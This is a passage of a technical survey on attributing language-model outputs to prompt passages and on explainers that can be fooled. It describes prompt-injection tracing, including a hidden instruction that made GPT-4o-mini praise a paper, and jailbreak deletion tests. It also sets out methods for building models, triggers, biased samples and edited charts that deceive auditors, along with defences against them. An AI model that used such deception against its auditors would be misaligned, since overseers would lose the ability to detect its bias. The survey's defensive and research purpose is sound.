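Both methods in the table are slow because they need a new model run for every combination of passages. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses attention weights, which the model computes anyway. When a language model produces a token, it gives every earlier token an attention weight, which determines how much of that token's information flows into the new one. AttnTrace feeds the model the prompt together with the bad answer and averages each prompt token's weight over all layers, all attention heads (the parallel attention units within each layer) and all tokens of the answer.

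Averaging these weights over a whole passage works poorly for two reasons. The first is that attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens, such as full stops, and the weights on the others are mostly noise. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest weights in each passage. The second is that the weights for each new token add up to 1, so passages that lead to the same answer have to share them, just as they split credit under Shapley values. The paper proves an upper limit on the largest weight, which is 1/m for m tokens with identical internal representations.

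To reduce the competition, AttnTrace draws 30 random samples, each with 40% of the passages, and scores each sample separately:

$$\alpha_t=\frac{1}{30}\sum_{b=1}^{30}\mathbb{1}[t\in C_b]\;e(C_b,t)$$

C_b is the b-th sample, and e(C_b, t) is the average of the five highest attention weights in passage t when only that sample is in the prompt. The indicator is 1 if the sample contains t and 0 otherwise. If 5 of 50 passages are planted, a sample contains two of them on average, so each planted passage gets a larger share of the attention than it would in the full prompt.

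Sampling also adds noise. A passage appears in 12 of the 30 samples on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. Because the sum is divided by 30 rather than by the number of samples containing the passage, chance alone can easily move a score by a fifth.

The next table compares precision and seconds per answer on the same data, for Llama-3.1-8B and for Qwen-2-7B.

| Dataset | TracLLM, Llama | AttnTrace, Llama | TracLLM, Qwen | AttnTrace, Qwen |
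|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.94, 404 s | 0.99, 21.7 s | 0.94, 374 s | 0.93, 20.1 s |
| NarrativeQA | 0.96, 645 s | 0.96, 44.0 s | 0.93, 547 s | 0.94, 30.4 s |
| QMSum | 0.98, 359 s | 0.99, 19.4 s | 0.93, 365 s | 0.94, 17.3 s |
| NQ | 0.89, 144 s | 0.96, 8.5 s | 0.89, 128 s | 0.98, 7.5 s |
| HotpotQA | 0.80, 135 s | 0.95, 8.1 s | 0.89, 127 s | 0.99, 7.1 s |
| MS-MARCO | 0.78, 96 s | 0.89, 5.8 s | 0.80, 103 s | 0.95, 5.2 s |

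AttnTrace is about 15 to 20 times faster, clearly more accurate on planted false statements, and about equally accurate on planted instructions. Its recall also stayed high when two planted texts worked only in combination, at 0.98 for instructions and 0.99 for false statements.

AttnTrace's scores don't mean the same thing as Shapley values. Attention weights are never negative, and they show where the model drew information from, not what it would have answered without a passage. An investigator can use the scores to choose which passages to examine first, but proving that those passages are responsible requires deleting them.

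Companies with closed models don't publish attention weights, so Wang and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same prompt and answer and used its attention instead. On MuSiQue, planted instructions fooled GPT-5 in 60% of cases, and in none after the researchers removed the five passages that Llama's attention pointed to. In another trial, they gave GPT-4o-mini an 18,350-word research paper containing a hidden instruction to review it favourably, and the model strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace, again using Llama, took 36 seconds to rank the segment with the instruction first. Llama can stand in for the closed models here because they respond to the same blunt instructions, but it would be less reliable for an answer that depended on a quirk of the closed model.

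Attackers can adapt to attribution methods, so a method may be less accurate against an attacker who expects it than on texts written without it in mind.

### A known sentence hidden in irrelevant text

Token-level scores look much worse than passage rankings in long prompts. In the 2025 conference paper *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid an invented fact in unrelated text, that the password to the zone of Hagazin is "Yin", and asked for the password at the end of the prompt. Once the model had answered correctly, they ran each explainer and measured the total share of credit that went to the opening instructions, the sentence with the password and the final question. They counted credit on any other token as an error.

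One of the six explainers in the comparison was a Shapley method, TokenSHAP (Roni Goldshmidt and Miriam Horovicz, 2024), which estimates a value for every token of a prompt by sampling. The others used gradients, attention or the model's predicted token probabilities. In prompts of 10,000 tokens, all six put between 94% and 99% of the credit on irrelevant text, with TokenSHAP at about 96%. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct. ABO is Zhang and colleagues' own method, which looks for the small boosts in attention to each token that make the answer more probable and uses them as scores.

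| Prompt length | Relevant tokens, share of the prompt | Credit on them, TokenSHAP | Credit on them, ABO | Average relevant token against average irrelevant one, TokenSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.20% | 15.54% | 45.34% | 2.4 times |
| 3,000 | 2.40% | 10.27% | 27.77% | 4.7 times |
| 5,000 | 1.44% | 6.37% | 18.92% | 4.7 times |
| 10,000 | 0.72% | 3.73% | 15.43% | 5.3 times |

The last column, which follows from the second and third, changes how to interpret the steep collapse that Zhang and colleagues describe in long prompts. The average relevant token stood out more in the longest prompts than in the shortest. But a prompt of 10,000 tokens has about 72 relevant tokens and 9,928 irrelevant ones, so even tiny scores on the irrelevant ones add up to most of the total. The stress test does show that the shares are unusable at this length, so a bar chart of 10,000 tokens is not a reliable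 division of credit.

The paper has some evidence that the ranking can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues deleted the 90% of tokens that an explainer ranked lowest and asked Qwen3-14B questions about what was left. The model answered 56.0% of the questions correctly with AT2, an attention-based method that had put only about 5% of the credit on the right tokens in the longest prompts, compared with 3.6% with a baseline that scored all tokens equally. They did not run TokenSHAP in this experiment.

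Some irrelevant tokens could still have very high scores that don't show up in the averages. In one example with AT2, much of the misplaced credit was on punctuation and common words such as "the". An investigator who looks only at the top five tokens might see only these. Passage-level methods avoid much of this problem because they only have to rank the right 100-word passage above the others.

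### Tokens, passages or concepts

Smaller units locate the cause more precisely but make it harder to list all of it. Wang and colleagues ran AttnTrace with three kinds of unit on prompts with three planted instructions, always returning five units. Paragraphs gave a precision of 0.57 and a recall of 1.0, 100-word passages gave 0.69 and 0.93, and sentences gave 0.91 and 0.69. Much of this difference comes from the fixed list of five, which limits precision for paragraphs because only three are planted, and limits recall for sentences because the three instructions can span more than five. Deleting the five returned units lowered the attack's success rate from 77% to 3% or less with every kind of unit.

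Concepts are another unit. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) introduces ConceptX, which scores only the words that carry most of the meaning and always leaves words like "the" and "not" in the text. To remove a concept, it either deletes it or replaces it with a neutral word or an antonym. The value function is the similarity between the model's new answer and a target, which can be the original answer, a reference text or a single word such as "harmful". Like TokenSHAP, ConceptX samples combinations and scores each concept by the average similarity with it minus the average without it. If every combination is equally likely to be drawn, this estimates the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that weights all subsets equally and doesn't guarantee efficiency.

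Amara and colleagues compared the two methods in three tasks:

| Task | Measure | TokenSHAP | ConceptX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the word "woman" or "man" added to a neutral request | Share of cases with the word ranked first or second | Under 10% | Over 50% |
| Delete the top word of a film review, Gemma-3-4B | Change in predicted sentiment | 0.333 | 0.193–0.297 |
| Delete the top word of a film review, Mistral-7B | Change in predicted sentiment | 0.236 | 0.227–0.253 |
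| Delete the top word of a jailbreak prompt, Mistral-7B | Share of attacks that still succeed (46.3% without deletion) | 31.2% | 24.2–31.5% |

A jailbreak prompt tries to get a model to produce something it should refuse. EnsembleSHAP, covered in the section on attributions with a guarantee, also has results on such prompts. The ranges cover different versions of ConceptX, and the best version varies by task.

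The first row is weaker evidence than it looks because ConceptX had fewer words to rank, which makes a place in the top two easier to reach. It is also unclear how high the gender word should rank. When the word received less credit with GPT-4o mini than with the other models, Amara and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4o mini was less biased. A low rank can therefore mean either that the explainer missed the word or that the model ignored it, and the test can't distinguish the two.

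Amara and colleagues attribute TokenSHAP's advantage on Gemma in the film reviews to the model's reliance on words such as "not", "no" and "without", which ConceptX never scores. In "not bad film", ConceptX could credit "bad" and "film" but not the word that reverses the meaning. The test is also indirect, because a separate RoBERTa classifier judged the change in sentiment, so a method can score well by finding a word that matters to RoBERTa.

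None of this is evidence about long prompts, because the jailbreak prompts and the prompts in a further test of faithfulness had fewer than 60 tokens. For a long prompt, it seems sensible to find the responsible passage first and then score the words or concepts inside it.

TokenSHAP is easy to confuse with TokenShapley (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a different method. TokenSHAP removes tokens from the prompt and runs the language model on what remains. TokenShapley stores a numerical representation of the words before each token in the supplied documents. For a given token of the answer, it finds the stored entries with the most similar preceding words and has them vote on the next token. The players are the document tokens, and v(S) is 1 if the tokens in S would vote for the token the model wrote, and 0 otherwise.

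This game can be solved exactly in on the order of N² steps for N document tokens, so there is no sampling noise. But the values explain the vote, not the language model. Xiao and colleagues designed the method for checking specific items in an answer, such as a year or a name, against the documents. A document token can get positive credit only if it matches the answer token. An instruction to write a glowing review could therefore determine every sentence of the answer and still get no positive credit, unless it contained the same words.

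## Models and explanation software built to mislead

Tracing a bad answer to its source in a long prompt works only if the model treats a shortened prompt like any other text and the software reports what it computed. Whoever supplies the model or the software can break these conditions. The prompt may then contain nothing deceptive, and the person misled is the one who asked for the explanation. The altered texts that the explainer generates trigger the deception.

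In the usual setting, a company wants to deploy a model that discriminates, and an auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs uses an explainer to look for bias. If the company makes the model look fair, researchers call this fairwashing.

### A model with a second rule for altered inputs

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that contain two rules and a detector, which estimates whether an input is ordinary or altered. The model applies a discriminatory rule to ordinary inputs and a decoy rule, which uses only harmless features, to altered ones. The discriminatory rule therefore decides the real cases, while LIME and SHAP, which work mostly with altered inputs, describe the decoy.

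Suppose a screening model gives a score of 4, which means rejection, to any unmasked application that contains a forbidden token z, such as the name of a religion. The application being explained also contains a harmless token h, and the explainer replaces the tokens it removes with masks. When a text contains a mask, the model ignores z and returns 4 if h is present and 0 otherwise.

| Tokens kept | Honest model | Dishonest model, masks | Dishonest model, deletion |
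|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h only | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| z only | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Shapley value of z** | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **Shapley value of h** | 0 | 4 | 0 |

With masks, the chart attributes the whole score to h. The values are exact for the scores that the model returned, so more samples would not correct them. Deleting h instead of masking it reveals the deception, because the remaining text contains no mask, so the model applies its real rule and the score stays at 4. Repeating the full calculation with deletion recovers the true values, as the last column shows. The section on tests develops this check.

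In a longer text, the explainer gets only one honest score, because every version except the complete one contains a mask. If g(S) is the decoy rule's score for the tokens in S and f is the real rule's score for the complete text, then token i gets

$$\phi_i=\phi_i(g)+\frac{f-g(N)}{n}$$

The first term is the token's value under the decoy rule, which is zero for z. The second term divides the gap between the two rules equally among all n tokens, because the gap appears only when the last token is added and every token is equally likely to be last. So z gets the same value as every other token that the decoy rule ignores. If a 20-token application contains z but not h, then f is 4, g(N) is 0 and every token gets 0.2. A chart showing equal values for every token should look suspicious when the application was rejected, though a reader might attribute it to the length of the text.

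### The original results

Slack and colleagues used tabular data, not text. Their three datasets covered defendants in Florida (COMPAS), crime rates in US communities, and German loan applicants. The real, discriminatory rule used only race or, for the loans, gender. The decoy rule used one or two other features, which for the first two datasets were made-up columns unrelated to race. The table gives the share of test cases in which the sensitive feature no longer ranked first in the explanation. The last column shows how often the model built to fool SHAP gave the same answer as the discriminatory rule.

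| Data | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Agreement with the discriminatory rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tried | 80% |

SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the efficiency property, which spreads credit over several features when no single one accounts for the score. The last column shows how the deception affected real cases. When the detector misclassified a real case as altered, the model applied the decoy rule, so it didn't do what its owner wanted on a quarter of the communities.

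The attack's success depends on how well the detector performs. In tests by Slack and colleagues, LIME resisted the attack until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.8, then failed almost completely. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but declined gradually.

Perturbed inputs are probably easier to detect in text. Ordinary users don't type mask tokens, so a model can detect them without error and without changing its behavior on real inputs. The closest setting in the original experiments, in which SHAP replaced every missing value with zero, made the attack more effective. Deleted tokens are harder to detect because people also write broken sentences, and fluent replacements from a language model should be harder still.

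### Discarding the false answers

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, proposed a defence called CAD-Defend, which uses conditional anomaly detection (CAD) to find answers that are unusual for their inputs. The auditor first collects realistic inputs and records the model's answers to them. For each altered input, CAD-Defend finds the 15 nearest realistic inputs and compares the model's answers. If the answer to the altered input doesn't fit the others, CAD-Defend discards that input and generates another.

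The tests used the same three datasets. The scores below measure how well an explanation's ranking matches the features the model used. Even good explanations score low because the formula divides by the number of features.

| Data and explainer | No attack | Attack with one decoy | Attack, with CAD-Defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, LIME | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| German Credit, LIME | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
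| Communities and Crime, LIME | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| COMPAS, SHAP | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| German Credit, SHAP | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Communities and Crime, SHAP | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

In the first five rows, the defence recovers nearly all of the loss or more. In the last row, SHAP did badly even without an attack, so the rise to 0.19 can't come only from undoing the attack. With LIME on the same data, race recovered second place but not first.

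A companion method, CAD-Detect, tests whether the model as a whole is built to mislead. It detected every attack without a false alarm at any threshold from 0 to 0.12 for SHAP, but only between 0.11 and 0.12 for LIME. An auditor would have to choose the threshold without knowing whether the model was built to mislead.

Both methods assume that the auditor has realistic inputs and that the owner runs the deception all the time. Realistic inputs can be expensive to collect, although a tenth of the COMPAS data was nearly enough. The auditor may also have to submit the altered inputs slowly so that the owner doesn't notice the audit.

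Discarding a model's false answers does not recover the true ones. In the token example, the real rule and the decoy rule agree only on texts that contain both z and h or neither. If CAD-Defend worked perfectly, those would be the only masked texts left, and they can't show which of the two tokens matters. The auditor would learn that the first chart was wrong but not that the model relied on z. On tables, the detector mistakes some altered inputs for real ones, so the model applies its real rule to them and the defence can use those answers. If a model recognises every mask, the defence has no such answers to use, and the auditor would need a different removal method.

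### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* lists combining several explanations as one defence. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) tried a simple version that multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. They hoped to combine LIME's resistance to weak detectors with SHAP's gradual decline under strong ones.

On COMPAS, Chauhan and colleagues first reproduced the earlier results almost exactly. The product's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, then fell gradually. They concede that nobody had built a detector against SHLIME itself, so they used the ones made for LIME and for SHAP. They also didn't check whether the product explains honest models well. One obvious flaw is that a feature with two negative values gets a positive product.

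A model's owner can fool both explainers at once. In *Explainable but Vulnerable*, Mia and Pritom (2025) trained one detector on altered inputs from both LIME and SHAP. The resulting models fooled both explainers on four cybersecurity datasets and were about as accurate as the originals. Mia and Pritom didn't test SHLIME, but multiplying two misleading explanations is unlikely to give a good one. In the token example, if LIME and SHAP both use masks, both give z a score of zero, so the product is also zero.

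### Checking explanations against real inputs only

Another reply, from Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, avoids altered inputs by testing whether the features that an explanation ranks highest can predict the model's answers on real data. For each case, their method, AXE, finds the real cases most similar to it on those features alone and predicts that the model will give the same answer as it gave to them. The explanation's score is the share of correct predictions.

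AXE was tested on rebuilt versions of the models of Slack and colleagues, using handwritten explanations that named either the sensitive feature or a decoy. It scored the true explanation higher in all ten comparisons. On COMPAS, with a model built to fool SHAP, the scores were 0.968 for race and 0.761 for the decoy. Two older checks picked the wrong explanation in 10 of 20 comparisons. These checks alter the features listed as important or unimportant and record how the output changes. They fail for the same reason as the explainers, because the model detects that the input has been altered.

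For the token example, the auditor would collect real applications and sort them by whether they contain z. Every application with z scores 4 and every one without it scores 0, whereas sorting by h would predict the scores poorly. This is easy if the suspicious token is common, but many tokens are rare, and AXE has only been tested on tabular data. AXE also measures how well a token predicts the model's scores, not whether the model uses it, so a word that usually appears alongside z would do well on AXE even if the model ignored it.

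There may be no general defense against this kind of deception. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a proof that, under natural conditions on the explanation method, someone can construct data and classifiers for which the explanations don't distinguish a fair model from an unfair one. It also describes a 2023 result that detecting fairwashing is NP-hard under certain assumptions, so an efficient method that works in every case is very unlikely. Neither result rules out detecting deception in particular cases.

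### Triggers hidden in the input

In the models described so far, the explainer sets off the deception by altering the input. The owner can also plant a backdoor that responds to a trigger in the input. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) presented one whose trigger, according to Carmichael and Scheirer, changes the model's prediction and its explanation at the same time. The attack targeted explainers that use gradients, not Shapley values.

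Shapley values respond differently because the explainer removes the trigger too. Suppose a model returns 4 if token z is present and 0 otherwise, but in texts that contain a trigger token t, the output depends on h instead of z. The owner adds t to the applications that the auditor will see. For a text with all three tokens, the values are 2 for z, 2 for h and 0 for t. Token z keeps half the credit because half of the partial texts lack the trigger. The trigger's contributions of +4 and −4 cancel, so a reader would probably overlook the trigger.

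The owner can mislead more effectively by putting the trigger in a part of the prompt that the explainer never removes, such as fixed instructions. Every partial text then contains the trigger, and the Shapley values are 0 for z and 4 for h. An auditor should therefore ask which parts of the prompt the explainer leaves in place and who wrote them.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, used a trigger to manipulate counterfactual explanations, which tell a rejected person what change to their data would reverse the decision. With one common method on the Communities and Crime data, they made the average change needed almost equal for the protected group (35.7) and everyone else (35.3), so the model looked fair. Adding the trigger, a small fixed perturbation, to the unprotected group's data cut that group's average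 to 1.8. With three other methods, the trigger made the required change 2.3 to 4.5 times smaller. The manipulated models' accuracy stayed within one percentage point of that of ordinary models.

### Choosing the data behind the explanation

Many explainers replace omitted features with values from a reference dataset called the background. Whoever chooses the background can alter the attributions without changing the model.

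Suppose an explainer replaces the forbidden word z with words from reference texts. If these words are all neutral, the score falls from 4 to 0 and z gets a Shapley value of 4. If nine in ten are other forbidden words that also score 4, the average score without z is 3.6, and z gets only 0.4. An auditor who uses the same reference texts will also get 0.4. The starting score of 3.6 would reveal this crude version, since a text with nothing in it should not be close to rejection.

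Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, found a subtler way to mislead an auditor. In their scenario, the auditor already knows that the model favours one group, and the company replies that legitimate features explain the gap. To check, the auditor computes Shapley values averaged over many people. The company cites privacy and provides data on only 200 people from each group. It samples the first group honestly but picks people from the second so that the sensitive feature gets little credit, while the model's outputs for them still resemble its outputs for the whole group.

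They ran 46 such attacks on four datasets. On COMPAS and a bank's marketing data, the sensitive feature typically lost about 90% of its attribution. On income records and the Communities and Crime data, it typically lost about half, though one attack removed 90%. In one example from the income data, gender moved from the most negative attribution to the sixth most negative. The auditor's two statistical tests on the samples consistently failed to detect the selection.

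Mia and Pritom nevertheless count biased sampling among the attacks with a reliable defence, and the defence they name is one of those two tests. That seems too optimistic, because Laberge and colleagues designed the selection to pass it. Drawing the sample independently would be safer, if the company allows it. The attack hides only one sensitive feature at a time, and it works only if the explainer fills in missing features without regard to the ones it kept. It cannot target explainers that delete or mask tokens, because they have no background data to bias.

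### Editing the explanation itself

A software supplier can also change the attributions after computing them. In the screening example, swapping the values of z and h produces the same false chart as the two-rule model, and the values still add up to 4. An auditor with access to the model would catch the swap by recomputing the values, but a rejected applicant who sees only the chart could not check them.

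Schneider, Meske and Vlachos studied manipulated explanations of text classifiers in *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2022). They used Grad-CAM, a gradient method, so the results don't carry over directly to Shapley values. According to Carmichael and Scheirer, Schneider's team tested two ways to detect the manipulation, both using a group of 35 separately trained neural networks for comparison. One learns from explanations that people have labelled as genuine or manipulated. The other needs no labels and checks whether a model's predictions can be reproduced from its explanations as well as the group's predictions can be from theirs. The team concluded that detection is difficult without knowledge of the subject, and that occasional manipulation can be hard to catch. CAD-Defend also has trouble catching occasional manipulation.

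### Swapping scores after the model has run

Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Unseen Hand*, consider an attacker who sits between the model and its users, such as a reseller or someone who runs the reporting system. The attacker knows each person's score and protected group but nothing about how the model works. The attacker ranks people by score and moves scores between people close together in the ranking. The list of scores stays the same, but some people now have a neighbour's score.

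The attack is meant to make both fairness statistics and SHAP charts look harmless. On a table of 520 patients, with a simple diabetes model, the gap between men and women in the rate of favourable outcomes was 0.47. One version of the attack reduced the gap to between 0.25 and −0.01, depending on the settings. The SHAP value of gender fell to effectively zero, but Khan and Khan show this for only one dataset and one model.

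Some of the fairness statistics got worse. On the diabetes data, a measure comparing the two groups' error rates, for which 0 is ideal, moved from 0.03 to as far as −0.26. On German Credit, the gap in favourable outcomes started at −0.06 and widened in five of six settings.

SHAP misses the swaps because Shapley values come from average scores, and swapping two scores leaves the average of the list unchanged. Khan and Khan credit an earlier paper with proving that exact Shapley values can't detect shuffling, though the same paper found that practical SHAP estimates sometimes did. A simple check might be to submit an application alone and then as part of a batch. A model that doesn't shuffle scores should give it the same score both times, but a shuffled score depends on the other applications in the batch.

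### Six attacks on cybersecurity data

Mia and Pritom compared six published attacks using tabular datasets about phishing, malware, network intrusions and fraudulent online shops. They used four models, ranging from logistic regression to neural networks, and chose one feature in each dataset for the attacker to hide.

| Procedure | Explainer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two rules and a detector | SHAP, LIME | Worked on every dataset and model |
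| Output shuffling | SHAP | One of three versions moved the feature from second place to last; the other two left it visible |
| Biased background data | SHAP | Worked best with explainers made for linear models and neural networks; with two others the hidden feature's importance stayed stable |
| Retraining the model to mislead LIME | LIME | Moved the feature from first to third place on the intrusion data, where the model's F1 score fell from 82 to 77 |
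| Searching for data that change the attributions | SHAP | Almost no change in the ranking (correlation of 0.92 or more) |
| Altering single inputs | Integrated Gradients | Succeeded for 8% of inputs on one dataset and for none on the other three |

The first four procedures, which need control over the model, its outputs or the background data, largely worked. The last two, which change only data values, barely worked and produced unrealistic inputs, such as a domain name whose length was not a whole number.

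That suggests that misleading an explanation is much easier for the supplier of a model than for the author of an input, at least on tabular data. However, the last procedure had no published code, so Mia and Pritom rebuilt it from its description, and some of the failure may be due to the rebuilt version. The original paper reported a success rate of at least 97.5%.

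## Why a manipulated explanation undermines trust in the model

How much harm a manipulated explanation does depends on what its reader goes on to conclude. Suppose a recruiter opens the Shapley chart for a CV that a screening model has accepted. If the chart makes the recruiter trust the model more, the reasoning probably goes like this:

1. "Leadership" and "budget" have the highest attributions.
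2. So the model relied on those words.
3. They are good reasons to invite someone, so the model judged this CV soundly.
4. So it will judge similar CVs soundly.

The chart shows only the first statement. Each of the other three requires a further assumption, and every kind of manipulation makes at least one of the four unsafe to rely on.

| Manipulation | Conclusion that no longer follows | Reason |
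|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the finished chart | These words have the highest attributions | The chart doesn't show the values that the explainer computed |
| The author repeats the decisive word | The model relied on the top-ranked words | The copies share the credit and drop down the list |
| The owner adds a second rule for altered texts | The model relied on the top-ranked words | The values describe the decoy rule |
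| The owner picks biased background data | The model relied on the top-ranked words | The comparison texts hide the sensitive word's effect |
| The author alters a few characters | The model judged this text soundly | The model doesn't process the altered string as the word that the reader sees |
| The author swaps in synonyms | The model will judge similar texts soundly | The chart may be exact, but only for wording that the author chose |
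| The owner puts a trigger in the texts that an auditor sees | The model will judge similar texts soundly | Without the trigger, the model follows another rule |

A failed inference from the chart to the model leaves the recruiter with no more and no less reason to trust the model than before opening the chart. The damage may be limited to one CV if the CV's author caused the problem, but if the supplier caused it, the recruiter has reason to doubt every other chart from that supplier and to ask what the supplier wanted to hide.

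Whether the words seem like good reasons also depends on the reader. Vadillo and colleagues describe an attack they call human error confirmation. An expert has misdiagnosed a medical image that the model classifies correctly, and the attacker alters the image so that the model makes the same mistake. If the explanation matched the expert's reasoning, it would look like independent support for that reasoning.

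### Why attributions are weak evidence even without an attacker

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP values cannot, in general, show what a model would do if one feature changed slightly, such as whether a slightly higher income would get a loan approved. For any attribution and any behaviour near the input, there is a model that has both. If a feature with an attribution of 4 increases slightly, the model's output could therefore rise, fall or stay the same.

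The proof covers every method that is complete (also called efficient) and linear. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients also has both properties.

For example, suppose a classifier scores the one-word review "excellent" at 4 and a mask token at 0, so the Shapley value of "excellent" is 4. That value would be the same whether the classifier scored "good" at 3 or at −3, because the explainer never runs the model on "good".

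To make the result precise, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader as someone running a test. Its sensitivity is the probability of concluding that the model responds to a feature when it does, and its specificity is the probability of concluding that it doesn't respond when it doesn't. Any test that uses only the attributions satisfies

$$\text{specificity}\;\le\;1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip has 0.5 for both, so it already reaches this limit.

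Both quantities are worst cases over all the models that the reader considers possible, so attributions could still work well on most models that people train. The proof assumes that features vary continuously, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to carry over to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. The background data must include values outside the small range in question. The possible models must include simple piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks can represent, so the theorem does not apply when only linear models are considered.

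Shapley values compare a word's presence with its absence, so a defender can fairly reply that they were never meant to predict the effect of small changes. That defence doesn't help the recruiter, whose final conclusion is about similar CVs.

Experiments suggest that the worst case is not rare. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, but did not test text. They then used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images.

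Their remedy is to query the model directly. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and the reader wants to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five runs at randomly chosen values would have about a 92% chance of detecting this and would never raise a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of features, reaching about 20,000 for ten features at once.

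Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation adds to what the reader knew from the answer alone. They call an explanation informative if the models consistent with both the answer and the explanation are, as a set, less able to fit random noise than those consistent with the answer alone. By this standard, SHAP is informative about shallow decision trees but not about decision trees in general. For linear models, SHAP values recover the coefficients.

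Günther and colleagues' theory concerns tabular data, but a large language model is much more complex than a shallow decision tree, so readers probably learn little about it from a chart of Shapley values alone. They suggest that developers add information, such as a guarantee that the model is simple or that the explanation holds for a whole region around the input. They doubt that such explanations would otherwise satisfy the European Union's AI Act, which gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation.

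A chart can also be right about one version of a model and wrong about the next. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers strongly correlated features, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. If a model is retrained 20 times with only the random seed changed, SHAP can rank income first in about half the runs and the debt ratio first in the other half. Averaging over many retrained models gives a stable result but leaves the correlated features tied. Anyone who extends trust from one version to the next should therefore expect the reasons in the chart to change, even without tampering.

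### Irrelevant inputs that rank first

In the on-off classifier from the first section, an input with no bearing on the answer got some credit. Such an input can even rank first. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the answer, and irrelevant otherwise. Their example classifier has four on-off inputs. It returns 1 if input 1 is off and exactly one of the other three is on, and 0 otherwise.

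When all four inputs are off, the output is 0. Keeping inputs 2, 3 and 4 off guarantees this whatever input 1 is, so input 1 is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 0.172, while the others are −0.120 each. The output is 1 only when input 1 is off, so fixing input 1 at "off" doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, although the output in this case is 0.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked every non-constant function of four on-off inputs, 65,534 in all. In 61.7% of them, Shapley values ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one for at least one setting of the inputs, and in 1.9% they ranked an irrelevant input first. Across the roughly one million combinations of function and setting, the rates were about 10% and 0.16%.

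These results assume that every combination of inputs is equally likely, which is far from true of words. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) extends the counterexamples to continuous functions of real-valued inputs. It also gives an example with two on-off inputs, both of which are on in the case to be explained. The output is 1 whenever input 1 is on. If input 1 is off, the output is 1.5 with input 2 on and −0.5 with input 2 off.

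| Inputs kept | Average output | 1 if the kept inputs guarantee the answer, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 | 0 |
| Input 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| Input 2 only | 1.25 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of input 1** | 0 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of input 2** | 0.25 | 0 |

With average outputs, input 1 gets nothing, although it alone guarantees the answer, and input 2 gets all the credit.

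Defenders can again say that the two methods answer different questions. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) counters that, for some classifiers, an input of the greatest importance gets a Shapley value of zero, and that earlier work justified Shapley values by how they treat features without influence. This is a reason not to take a zero to mean that the model ignored the word, but it doesn't show an error in the arithmetic.

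The two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. *The Explanation Game* (2025) calls for abandoning existing SHAP scores where rigour matters most, but it keeps the Shapley formula and replaces the value function. The last column of the table uses the new value function, which gives input 1 all the credit.

This alternative to SHAP is also hard to apply to text, because its guarantee has to hold for every possible substitution of the missing words. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues check the guarantee only on a sample of inputs. They compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, none of them text, using an overlap score that is 1 for identical rankings. Their finding of "essentially no correlation" seems too strong, because although the average overlap was 0.2 or less on five datasets, it was 0.70 and 0.84 on two others. The comparison also can't show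 which ranking would be more useful to a reader.

### How people respond to wrong explanations

Some older experiments on feature attributions suggest that readers are not suspicious enough to keep a weak inference from doing damage. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) note in *When AI Persuades* that Lakkaraju and colleagues misled experts with explanations designed to do so. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI whether or not it was right.

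The two 2026 papers report detailed numbers, but they tested explanations that language models wrote in prose, so their results apply to Shapley charts only by analogy.

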